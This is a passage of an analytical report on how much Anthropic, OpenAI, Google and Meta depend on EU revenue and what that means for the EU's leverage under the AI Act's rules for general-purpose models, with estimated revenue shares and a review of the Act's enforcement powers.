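# How much frontier AI companies depend on European revenue, and what that means for the EU's leverage

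## What is market-access leverage, and what does the EU ask of frontier AI companies?

The European Union's 27 countries, with about 450 million people, share one market. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for artificial intelligence across that market. Some of those rules apply to frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can write, program, translate and answer questions). Four of these firms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in the United States, where EU law has no force of its own. They still have a reason to follow it because they want European customers.

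Market-access leverage is a government's power to make a foreign company follow its rules as a condition of selling in its market. It depends on how much the company would lose without that market and how likely the company thinks the regulator is to shut it out. These two factors multiply, so leverage is weak when either is very small, even if the other is large.

For illustration, suppose a company sells $40 billion a year worldwide, 15% of it in the EU, and keeps 50 cents of each dollar after the direct cost of serving the customer (its contribution margin). Losing the EU market for a year would cost it $3 billion. If the company sees a 5% chance that breaking a rule would shut it out for a year, the expected cost of breaking it is $150 million, so complying makes financial sense if it costs less than that. At a 1% chance, the expected cost falls to $30 million. The company's decision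 depends on its own guess about what the regulator will do, which may be quite different from what the regulator intends.

### Bradford's five conditions

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the law professor Anu Bradford named the way EU rules spread around the world through companies' decisions. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, sets out five conditions for this to happen.

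The EU's leverage over a company depends partly on the size of the EU market relative to the company's other sales. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had a strong presence in the EU, adjusted to it, but it barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars there. The EU also has less leverage over a company that can easily sell elsewhere. This could matter a good deal for AI, since a company short of computing capacity could recover part of the revenue lost in Europe by using the chips that now serve Europeans for other customers.

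A large market gives a government leverage only if the government also has regulatory capacity, by which Bradford means institutions that can write and enforce rules, and in particular can keep out firms that break them. The government must also want strict rules, because a company that sells one product everywhere has to build it for the strictest regulator. And what the government regulates must be unable to move away. Consumers mostly stay where they live, so a company has to follow the local rules to sell to them. Capital can leave, so Bradford expects that an EU tax on financial transactions could push trading to other financial centres. An AI company could also move its offices and training runs out of Europe, but the EU's rules for models apply to selling in Europe, so moving would not exempt it.

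The remaining condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is that a company finds it impractical, or not worth the money, to keep a separate version of its product for each region. The other four conditions are enough for the EU to govern what companies sell in Europe, but its rules spread abroad only when this one also holds. The EU can therefore have a great deal of market-access leverage without producing a Brussels Effect.

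### How the conditions apply to AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tested the idea against the Commission's draft of the AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They kept five factors but widened some of them. Market size became one of several market properties, alongside how few companies dominate the industry and how many countries they sell in. They also considered whether customers outside the EU might turn away from a product that EU rules had made worse or more expensive.

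Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledged that their estimate of the EU's share of the AI market is rough. European spending on AI, including in non-EU countries such as Norway and Switzerland, was about $17 billion in 2021 out of $85 billion worldwide, or 20%. The Commission's estimate was 22%, which assumed that the EU's share of AI would match its share of software. The EU's share of world economic output gave 15%, and Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that the true share was probably no lower than that. All three figures describe Europe's share of the world AI market, not the share of any one company's revenue that comes from the EU. That share could be well below 15% for a company with an unusually American customer base and well above it for one with a global consumer product.

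Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to regulate AI more strictly than the United States, but they were less sure it would have the capacity to enforce its rules. The draft Act left most enforcement to national authorities, for which the European Commission, the EU's executive, foresaw between 1 and 25 extra staff per country. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, was a discouraging precedent. By one campaign group's count in 2021, 98% of the major cases that other countries had referred to Ireland's regulator were still unresolved. This worry only partly applies to the final Act, which has the Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models, without having to wait for 27 national offices.

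Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful idea for frontier models is early forking, which happens when a rule forces a company to split off a European version early in development. A company can meet some rules by changing the finished product, such as by adding a label or a filter, and it can do this in Europe alone at little cost. Other rules affect earlier choices, such as which training data to use, and a separate European version then requires a second training run and a second product to maintain for years. They thought a Brussels Effect likely for some foundation models (their term for general-purpose models), depending on whether the rules would force differences that early.

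### What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

The model rules cover any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever that company has its seat, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Every provider has a basic set of duties, which stand in the European Commission's *Article 53* text:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and the results of evaluation, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request.
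- It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties.
- It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify works whose owners have opted out of data mining.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers that openly release a model, including its architecture and its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), are exempt from the two documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models classed as "with systemic risk".

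The frontier companies' best models are meant to fall into that class. The law presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can add other models based on their capabilities or impact. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, sets out the extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

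Few of these duties are easy to carry out for Europe alone. Securing a model's weights protects them for every customer, and the results of a dangerous-capability test apply wherever people use the same model. Once a training summary is published for the EU, anyone can read it. The copyright policy comes closest to early forking, because a company has to respect European opt-outs before it trains a model. A company can confine the paperwork to Europe and, more importantly, decide which features to switch on there. The Article 55 duties therefore look like good candidates for a Brussels Effect, although a company that already tests and secures its models for its own reasons is not changing much because of the EU.

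Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, turns them into concrete steps. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it commits to write a framework for judging and limiting severe risks, apply that framework to each such model, and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. Signatories must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. With some exceptions, they must also use independent outside evaluators.

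Signing the Code is voluntary. But until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, whereas a company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes a company's dealings with its regulator more predictable, which probably helps explain why, according to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed.

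### Fines, withdrawal and the dates

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, refuses to give information or gives false information, denies the Commission access to a model for evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The provider has a right to be heard before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

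*Article 93* gives the European Commission the power that matters most for leverage. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. If a provider of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

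The threat of exclusion depends more on the company's cooperation than the phrase "withdraw or recall" suggests. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company withdraw a model, but the article does not describe the Commission blocking one directly. The Act's sanction for ignoring the request is a fine under Article 101, with the same 3% ceiling. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments in its list of what the Commission must weigh, but sets no rate for them. On paper, then, a company that refused to withdraw a model would face another fine, and perhaps several. Few large companies would want to operate in open breach of a formal decision, though, and their business customers would want it even less.

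The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk uses. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows from the consolidated text.

| Rule or power | Article | Applies from |
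|---|---|---|
| Duties for all general-purpose models | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Requests for information, and access to models for evaluation | 91, 92 | 2 August 2026 |
| Requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | 2 August 2026 |
| Fines on model providers | 101 | 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for models already on sale before 2 August 2025 | 111 | 2 August 2027 |

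So for a year the companies had duties but faced no penalties for breaching them. The Commission can now impose penalties, but in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* it calls private technical talks with the companies its "first tool of choice" and expects to use its formal powers where those talks fall short. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so OpenAI answers to the same office for ChatGPT as for the model underneath it.

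### Five ways to respond

A company that faces these rules can comply everywhere, make an EU-only version, delay or withhold a product, leave the EU market, or defy the rules and risk the penalty. It can make different choices for different products.

A Brussels Effect occurs when a company chooses to comply with EU rules everywhere. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a company that has decided to stay in the EU makes this choice by comparing two costs. The first is the cost of extending compliance to the rest of the world, plus any sales lost there because the compliant product is worse. The second is the cost of building and maintaining two products. If the second is higher, the company sells the European product everywhere. The fixed costs of compliance, such as working out a testing procedure, don't affect the choice because the company has to pay them to stay in the EU anyway.

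An EU-only version is the better choice for a company when the opposite is true, most plausibly for features built on top of the model. The EU then gets what it asked for inside its borders, but people elsewhere don't benefit.

Delaying or withholding a product is a milder form of exit, because the company gives up some sales but keeps the rest of its European business. The duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, so a company that holds a model back for six months has no duties for it under these articles during that time. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a gradual effect, with firms taking longer to launch in Europe as the burden grew. Delaying or withholding a model also puts some pressure on European governments, since businesses without the newest model have a reason to complain to them.

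A company that leaves the EU is certain to lose the whole market, while one that stays and defies the rules only risks losing it. If its European sales are sizeable, leaving makes sense only if compliance would cost more than those sales earn, minus what the company could earn by using the freed capacity elsewhere. Leaving is also difficult for a company with many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can cover models that are part of a larger AI system, or that a company uses internally for processes essential to a service it offers to others. Google, for example, probably couldn't escape the rules by closing its Gemini app in Europe if the same model still ran in its search engine there.

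The likelihood of enforcement matters when a company defies the Act. (Declining to sign the Code does not count as defiance, since the Act allows other ways to comply.) For the invented company with $40 billion in sales, the largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, well under the $3 billion it earns from the EU in a year. If it puts the chance of that fine at 10% and the chance of a year's exclusion at 1%, defiance costs it an average of $150 million a year, $120 million of it from the fine. With odds like these, most of the deterrent comes from the fine, which depends on worldwide turnover regardless of how much the company sells in Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from AI, so 3% of turnover is 3% of AI revenue. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, so if the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine could equal a large part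 of everything they make from selling AI in Europe.

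## How much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from Europe?

Anthropic probably earns between 8% and 14% of its revenue in the EU, and OpenAI perhaps between 10% and 18%. Neither company appears to publish the figure. Anthropic's range is based on a reported split between American and foreign sales, plus two assumptions. OpenAI seems to have released nothing comparable, so its range is based on indirect evidence and is less reliable.

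### Anthropic's total

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses and software developers. The best evidence on its sales is its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add the third quarter. The figures below for the period up to June come from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Those for the third quarter come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra that draws on the amended filing.

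| Period | Anthropic's recognised revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion |

Revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025. In the twelve months to the end of September, it was about $35.3 billion.

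All of this is recognised revenue, meaning sales booked for a past period. Newspapers more often quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, while four times the third quarter's sales gives $68 billion. Both numbers can be right, because a growing company sells more in its latest month than in an average month of the previous quarter. A claim like "Anthropic earns $5 billion in Europe" is therefore hard to interpret without the total it refers to. At an 11% share, the EU would have brought Anthropic about $500 million in 2025, about $3.9 billion in the year to September 2026, and nearly $9 billion a year at October's pace.

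### The foreign third

American accounting rules require a listed company to split its revenue between its home country and all foreign countries combined. It must report a foreign country separately only if sales there are material. The EU is not a country, so a company can follow these rules without reporting its EU revenue.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short item that the Chinese financial site took from the newswire Cailian. The item also put sales through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google at about 47% of revenue, and subscriptions at under 20%. It appeared on 30 September, four weeks before the public filing, so its source was probably the confidential draft that Anthropic had prepared in June. Reuters and the Financial Times had published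 the draft's contents two days before the item appeared, according to Deutscher's *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (2026).

The rest of the calculation depends on a number from a two-sentence newswire item, which is weak support. The item's other figures are at least consistent with later information. It put subscriptions at "under 20%" of revenue for 2025, and Sacra, using the amended filing, puts them at 21% for the first nine months of 2026. Sacra's profile doesn't break revenue down by region.

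The figure's age is a bigger problem than its source. In 2025 Anthropic took in $4.6 billion, about an eighth of what it took in over the twelve months to September 2026. A few large contracts could have raised or lowered the foreign share a lot since then. Applying the 2025 share to 2026 sales means assuming that American and foreign sales grew at about the same rate.

### From a third to an EU share

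Estimating EU revenue from revenue outside the United States takes two steps. The first is to estimate the share that comes from EMEA, the reporting region that covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The second is to estimate the share of EMEA revenue that comes from the 27 EU countries.

| Step | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside the US | 33% | 33% | Reported, for 2025 |
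| EMEA's part of that foreign revenue | 40% | 60% | Assumed |
| EMEA's part of all revenue | 13% | 20% | Calculated |
| The EU's part of EMEA revenue | 60% | 70% | Assumed |
| The EU share | 8% | 14% | Calculated |

Economic output gives some support to the assumed figures. Excluding China and Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, EMEA produces roughly half of the world's output outside the United States, and the EU produces about three-fifths of EMEA's. If spending on Claude followed economic output exactly, the EU share would be about 10%.

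Spending on AI does not follow output exactly. Most of Africa probably spends much less on AI than its output would suggest, which raises the EU's share of EMEA revenue. Britain, with its large financial and technology industries and no language barrier, lowers that share, as do Gulf governments that are spending heavily on AI. In Asia, Japan, South Korea and India have many programmers, and programming is one of the main uses of Claude. Because these differences don't clearly favor a higher or lower figure, the estimate is a range. If the EU made up only half of EMEA revenue, the bottom of the range would drop to just under 7%.

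If foreign customers supply a third of Anthropic's revenue, as reported, the EU share as Anthropic records it can't exceed a third. This is the only limit in the calculation that needs no assumption about regions. The EU share could reach 15%, the lowest plausible figure that Siegmann and Anderljung gave for the EU's part of the world AI market, only if the EU supplied 45% of Anthropic's foreign revenue. That would leave 55% for Britain, Japan, India, Canada, Australia and every other foreign country. This is possible, but it would make the EU an unusually good market for Anthropic compared with the rest of the world.

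Companies that publish regional sales usually report a figure for EMEA, not the EU. Treating the EMEA share as the EU share would overstate it by between 43% and 67%, on the assumptions above. A company that reported 20% of its revenue from EMEA would get roughly 12 to 14% from the countries where the AI Act applies. London is the most important EMEA market outside the EU. A British bank's spending on Claude counts as European in a sales presentation, but the Commission has no authority over it.

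### Where a customer is located

The calculation also depends on Anthropic knowing where its customers are. Nearly half of its sales in 2025 went through partners. A company that already buys computing from Amazon, for instance, can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and pay on the same bill. Anthropic then relies on the partner for information about the end customer, and a record of the sale might show the partner's location instead of the customer's.

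If a record gives Seattle as the location of a customer in Stuttgart, European revenue is counted as American. Suppose that foreign customers account for the same share of partner sales as of direct sales, and that Anthropic's records place half of the foreign partner sales in the United States. The true foreign share would then be about 44%, not a third, and the EU share would be between 10% and 18%. The one-half figure is invented to illustrate how much the error could matter.

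The figures can also overstate European revenue. Amazon's cloud business bills many of its customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa through a company in Luxembourg, and Google's uses one in Ireland, so a sale to a customer in Dubai could look like a sale inside the EU. Undercounting Europe seems the larger risk because both partners have their headquarters in the United States, but this depends on how Anthropic assigns sales to countries.

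Even perfect records would miss some of the European demand for Anthropic's models. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and many of its large customers are software companies that build Claude into products they sell around the world. When a developer in Berlin pays an American company for a programming tool that runs on Claude, Anthropic records an American sale.

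That indirect demand could add several percentage points to the share of Anthropic's revenue that gives the EU leverage. If two such customers supplied 25% of its revenue and made 15% of their own sales in the EU, nearly 4% of Anthropic's revenue would depend on EU users without being counted as European. Anthropic could lose that revenue by leaving the EU if its customers could no longer sell products there that use Claude. The EU's model rules can apply to a model built into a larger system, so Anthropic could not safely count on keeping all of it.

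Anthropic's revenue has since become a little less concentrated. Sacra reports that no single customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the largest five still supplied about 25%. If the two big customers of 2025 were American, foreign customers accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's remaining revenue that year. All else equal, the foreign share of total revenue would rise as those two customers' share fell. This is one reason the EU share for 2026 might be in the upper half of the 8 to 14% range, though a new American contract of similar size would cancel the effect.

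### Gross and net booking

How companies book sales through partners also affects their revenue totals. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a partner's cloud service, the partner keeps part of it. Anthropic can book the full $100 as revenue and list the partner's cut as a cost (gross booking), or book only what it receives (net booking). *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that Anthropic books sales through cloud partners gross and counts the partners' cut as a sales and marketing expense. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* is more cautious, reporting that Anthropic does this for some of its cloud sales, while OpenAI treats certain sales of its own differently.

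Subtracting partners' cuts changes the EU share of revenue much less than it changes the dollar amounts. For example, partners might take 25% of the sales they handle, and the EU might account for 11% of gross revenue. If European customers used partners as often as everyone else, the EU share of net revenue would also be 11%, because the cut would reduce EU and worldwide revenue by the same proportion. European customers may well use partners more, since large companies like to buy through suppliers they have already approved, and the big cloud services offer to keep data in European data centres. But even if 70% of EU sales went through partners, against 47% worldwide, the EU share of net revenue would fall only to about 10.3%.

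Gross booking has a larger effect on what European revenue is worth to Anthropic. A sale through a partner adds as much revenue as a direct sale but leaves Anthropic less money after costs. If a larger share of sales goes through partners in Europe than in the US, losing a dollar of European revenue hurts Anthropic slightly less than losing a dollar of US revenue.

### OpenAI's total

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to consumers and companies, and its GPT models to developers. Its revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn* (Kitson, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal had the same figure. These numbers come from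 press reports, while Anthropic's come from a filing for which its directors are legally responsible.

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That is again higher than four times third-quarter sales, which would be $40 billion. At that rate, September would have brought in about $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, leaving $5.8 billion for July and August together.

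OpenAI had indicated annualised revenue of $70 billion for September before it told investors that the run rate was $20 billion lower, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's does.

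Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's sales were running at $70 billion a year in September, not far from Sacra's estimates for Anthropic of $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's $80 billion therefore overstates the gap between the two companies. The $50 billion figure is still the better one for judging the EU's leverage over OpenAI, because a company cares about the money it keeps. When a French insurer buys a GPT model through Microsoft's cloud, most of what it pays may never reach OpenAI.

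### Signs of OpenAI's European share

Four kinds of public information bear on the share of that $50 billion that comes from the EU.

OpenAI has its EU headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish subsidiary that signs contracts with its European customers has to file annual accounts. Those accounts could in principle show how much revenue OpenAI gets from Europe, but that depends on what the subsidiary does for the group. If it sells ChatGPT to Europeans on its own behalf, its turnover is close to what European customers paid. If it only provides services to its American parent, the parent typically covers its costs and adds a small margin, so its turnover reflects salaries and rent.

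Reported revenue makes the two cases easy to tell apart. Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin* puts OpenAI's Irish staff at just over 120. A pure service company of that size might report tens of millions of dollars, while a company that books even a tenth of OpenAI's sales would report billions.

The accounts would still need adjusting for three reasons. They come out many months after the year they cover, and OpenAI's sales nearly tripled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. A company that signs contracts with European customers may serve Switzerland or Norway as well as the EU. And sales through Microsoft may not appear in that company's accounts.

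**User counts.** The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users worldwide. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 15%.

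The 15% is a rough estimate because it divides a monthly count of EU users by a weekly count of all users. A monthly count includes people who visit only occasionally, which makes the estimate too high. But the EU count also leaves out Europeans who used ChatGPT without search, which has the opposite effect. There is no good way to tell which error is larger, but probably between a tenth and a fifth of ChatGPT's users were in the EU.

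In August 2025, the research firm Appfigures estimated that Americans accounted for about 38% of all spending in the ChatGPT mobile app since its launch, with Germany second at about 5%. Germany produces roughly a quarter of the EU's output, so if the other member states had spent in proportion to theirs, the EU's share would have been a little over 20%. This is probably an upper limit, because Germany was the biggest market after the United States and most other member states probably spent less relative to their output. A range of 12 to 20% for the whole EU seems reasonable.

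App spending is useful because it measures money, but it leaves out website subscriptions, company contracts and developers' payments for access to the models. It is therefore some evidence about OpenAI's consumer business but almost none about the rest.

OpenAI often makes announcements about Europe, but they rarely include revenue. Telecompaper reported that OpenAI promised 200 jobs in Dublin on top of the 250 it had announced in July 2026, which would nearly quadruple its Irish staff. This hiring suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect to leave the market, but it reflects Irish tax, talent and government support as well as sales, so the number of jobs can't be used to estimate a share of revenue.

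### Why users overstate revenue

User counts are the easiest of these figures to find, but they are likely to overstate the EU's importance. A student in Lisbon who uses the free version counts as one user, and so does an engineer in Seattle whose employer pays thousands of dollars a month for her usage.

Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each bringing in at least $100,000, accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%. Because spending was so concentrated, counting people would have been almost useless for finding out where Anthropic's revenue came from.

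Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the United States accounted for about 22% of the use of its Claude app. Yet Americans supplied about two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue that year. The rest of the world therefore accounted for about 78% of use but only about a third of revenue. If the same ratio of revenue share to usage share held for OpenAI's EU users, who make up 15% of its users, they would supply roughly 6% of its revenue.

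That would be too pessimistic for the EU, for two reasons. The rest of the world includes India and Brazil, where people use these products a lot but can afford to spend less on them than Europeans. ChatGPT is also much more of a consumer product than Claude, and consumer subscriptions are spread more evenly between countries than large company contracts. The app-store estimate supports this, with about 62% of spending in the ChatGPT app coming from outside the United States, compared with a third of Anthropic's total revenue. Europeans may make up a larger share of paying subscribers than of users. The overstatement comes from business sales, where American companies have been the biggest buyers.

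### A range for OpenAI

A rough estimate of the EU's share of OpenAI's revenue can treat consumer and business revenue separately. App-store and user figures suggest an EU share of 12 to 20% for consumer revenue. There is no direct evidence for business revenue, so this estimate uses Anthropic's 8 to 14%, assuming that European companies choose between American suppliers in much the same way as other companies do. It also assumes that consumers supply 50 to 70% of OpenAI's revenue.

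The low case is then half of 12% plus half of 8%, or 10%. The high case is 70% of 20% plus 30% of 14%, or about 18%. The middle of each range gives an EU share of 14%.

The OpenAI estimate uses the Anthropic range, so if Anthropic's records undercount European customers who buy through partners, both estimates are too low. The app-store figure is also more than a year old and covers ChatGPT's early years, when the product was new in most countries. Published accounts showing OpenAI's sales to European customers would be better evidence than all of these signs combined.

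OpenAI probably gets a larger share of its revenue from Europe than Anthropic does, mainly because it sells so much to consumers. The ranges overlap a good deal, and the difference doesn't mean that European businesses prefer OpenAI.

The table applies both ranges to the latest totals. The Anthropic rows all use the same share because the only reported split is for 2025.

| Company and period | Total revenue | Status of the total | EU share: middle (range) | Implied EU revenue | Confidence in the EU figure |
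|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion, recognised | Disclosed | 11% (8–14%) | $0.4–0.6 billion | Medium: one reported split, two assumptions |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | $35.3 billion, recognised | Calculated from disclosed figures | 11% (8–14%) | $2.8–4.9 billion | Medium to low: also assumes the 2025 split still holds |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $80 billion, run-rate | Estimated by Sacra | 11% (8–14%) | $6–11 billion a year | Low: the total is an estimate as well |
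| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion, run-rate | Reported in the press | 14% (10–18%) | $5–9 billion a year | Low: no reported split, and older indirect data |

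## How much of Google's and Meta's AI revenue comes from Europe?

The EU probably accounts for 13 to 18% of Google's AI revenue and 15 to 17% of Meta's. That would be about $3–11 billion a year for Google and $2–7 billion for Meta. These estimates are rougher than those for Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither Google nor Meta appears to publish even its worldwide AI revenue.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports revenue by product in one table and by region in another, so outsiders can't tell how much of its cloud revenue is European. Much of what AI earns for both companies also comes from better advertising. A model picks a more relevant ad, more people click on it, and the advertiser pays as before. *Alphabet Reports Strong Q2 With AI Momentum Driving Growth* (Whiting, 2026) says that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describes AI both as a profitable business of its own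 and as a driver of the company's other businesses. Only the revenue from AI as its own business would be easy to count.

### What the regional figures cover

Alphabet earned $117.2 billion of its $402.8 billion revenue in 2025, or 29%, from customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). The share was 27% in the second quarter of 2026 (Alphabet, 2026). Meta reports revenue for a narrower region, "Europe", which includes Russia and Turkey but not the Middle East and Africa. That region supplied $46.6 billion of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025, or 23%, the same share as in 2023 and 2024.

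We assume the EU accounts for 60–70% of Google's revenue in its region, the same range as for Anthropic, and 65–75% of Meta's. Meta's range is higher because its region excludes the Gulf and Africa. Neither range is higher still because Britain has a very large online advertising market. On these assumptions, the EU provides 16–20% of Google's total revenue and 15–17% of Meta's.

Both companies assign revenue by the customer's address, and the customer for an ad is the advertiser. If a retailer in Shenzhen pays Meta to reach shoppers in Lyon, Meta records the sale in Asia, even though it would lose that sale if it lost its French users. In 2024, customers in China paid Meta about $18 billion, 11% of its revenue. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so nearly all of those ads were for people elsewhere. If a fifth of that money paid for ads shown in the EU, counting it as EU revenue would add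 about two percentage points to the EU's share of Meta's total. Ads that EU companies buy to reach people outside the EU have the opposite effect, but probably a smaller one.

### AI that Google and Meta sell directly

Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure includes AI sales, but also ordinary data storage, office software and chip rentals to other AI companies. The AI Act's model duties fall on whoever provides the model, so a Commission decision about Gemini, Google's family of models, would not stop Google from renting out chips.

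It is better to add up revenue from three products that depend on Gemini itself. The first is developer access, for which developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. They were using nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The second is Gemini Enterprise, a workplace product. Pichai told investors in the *Q4 earnings call* that it had over 8 million paid seats at the end of 2025. Its monthly active paying users grew 40% in the following quarter, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The third is paid subscriptions that include Gemini. These are some of the 350 million paid subscriptions of all kinds that Alphabet reported on the same call, most of which are for YouTube and the storage service Google One.

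| Google product | Assumptions | Worldwide revenue, yearly pace |
|---|---|---|
| Model access for developers | Average price of $0.30 to $1 per million tokens | $5–17 billion |
| Gemini Enterprise | 15–22 million paid seats, $10–25 a month each | $2–7 billion |
| Consumer AI plans | 25–50 million subscribers, $10–15 a month each | $3–9 billion |
| Total | | $10–33 billion |

The token price is the weakest assumption and has the largest effect on the estimate. The assumed price is low because Pichai calls the cheap Flash models the "workhorse" of the lineup, and because most tokens are text the model reads, which costs less than text it writes. The top of the seat range assumes that growth of 40% a quarter continued until autumn.

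We assume the EU's share of Google's AI sales falls in the same ranges we used for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are 8 to 14% of business sales and 12 to 20% of consumer sales. This puts Google's revenue from AI sold directly in the EU at between $1 billion and $5 billion a year.

Alphabet's regional figures suggest that the lower half of that range is more likely. EMEA supplied 29% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18% of the growth over the following year, while the United States supplied 64%. Cloud accounted for nearly half of the growth. If EMEA also supplied 29% of the growth outside Cloud, it supplied only about 6% of the growth in Cloud. A few American AI companies renting chips could explain much of this, so the figures are weaker evidence of who buys Gemini. They do suggest that the United States accounts for a much larger share of Google's newest revenue than of its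 older revenue.

Meta sells very little AI. Advertising brought in $50.1 billion of its $51.2 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). Its apps earned another $690 million, mostly from fees businesses pay to send WhatsApp messages and from subscriptions to verified accounts. These aren't sales of AI in the sense that a Claude subscription is.

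That may be changing. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta launched Muse and Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026). Suppose Meta now sells up to $2 billion of AI a year, most of what its apps earned outside advertising a year earlier. At the EU's usual share of Meta's revenue, EU customers would pay at most $0.3 billion of that.

### AI inside advertising

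One way to measure AI's part in advertising is to count all the spending that passes through AI tools. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said advertisers were spending more than $60 billion a year through the company's fully automated advertising tools, which was about 30% of its advertising revenue. But most of those advertisers were probably customers already and would have spent much of the money anyway.

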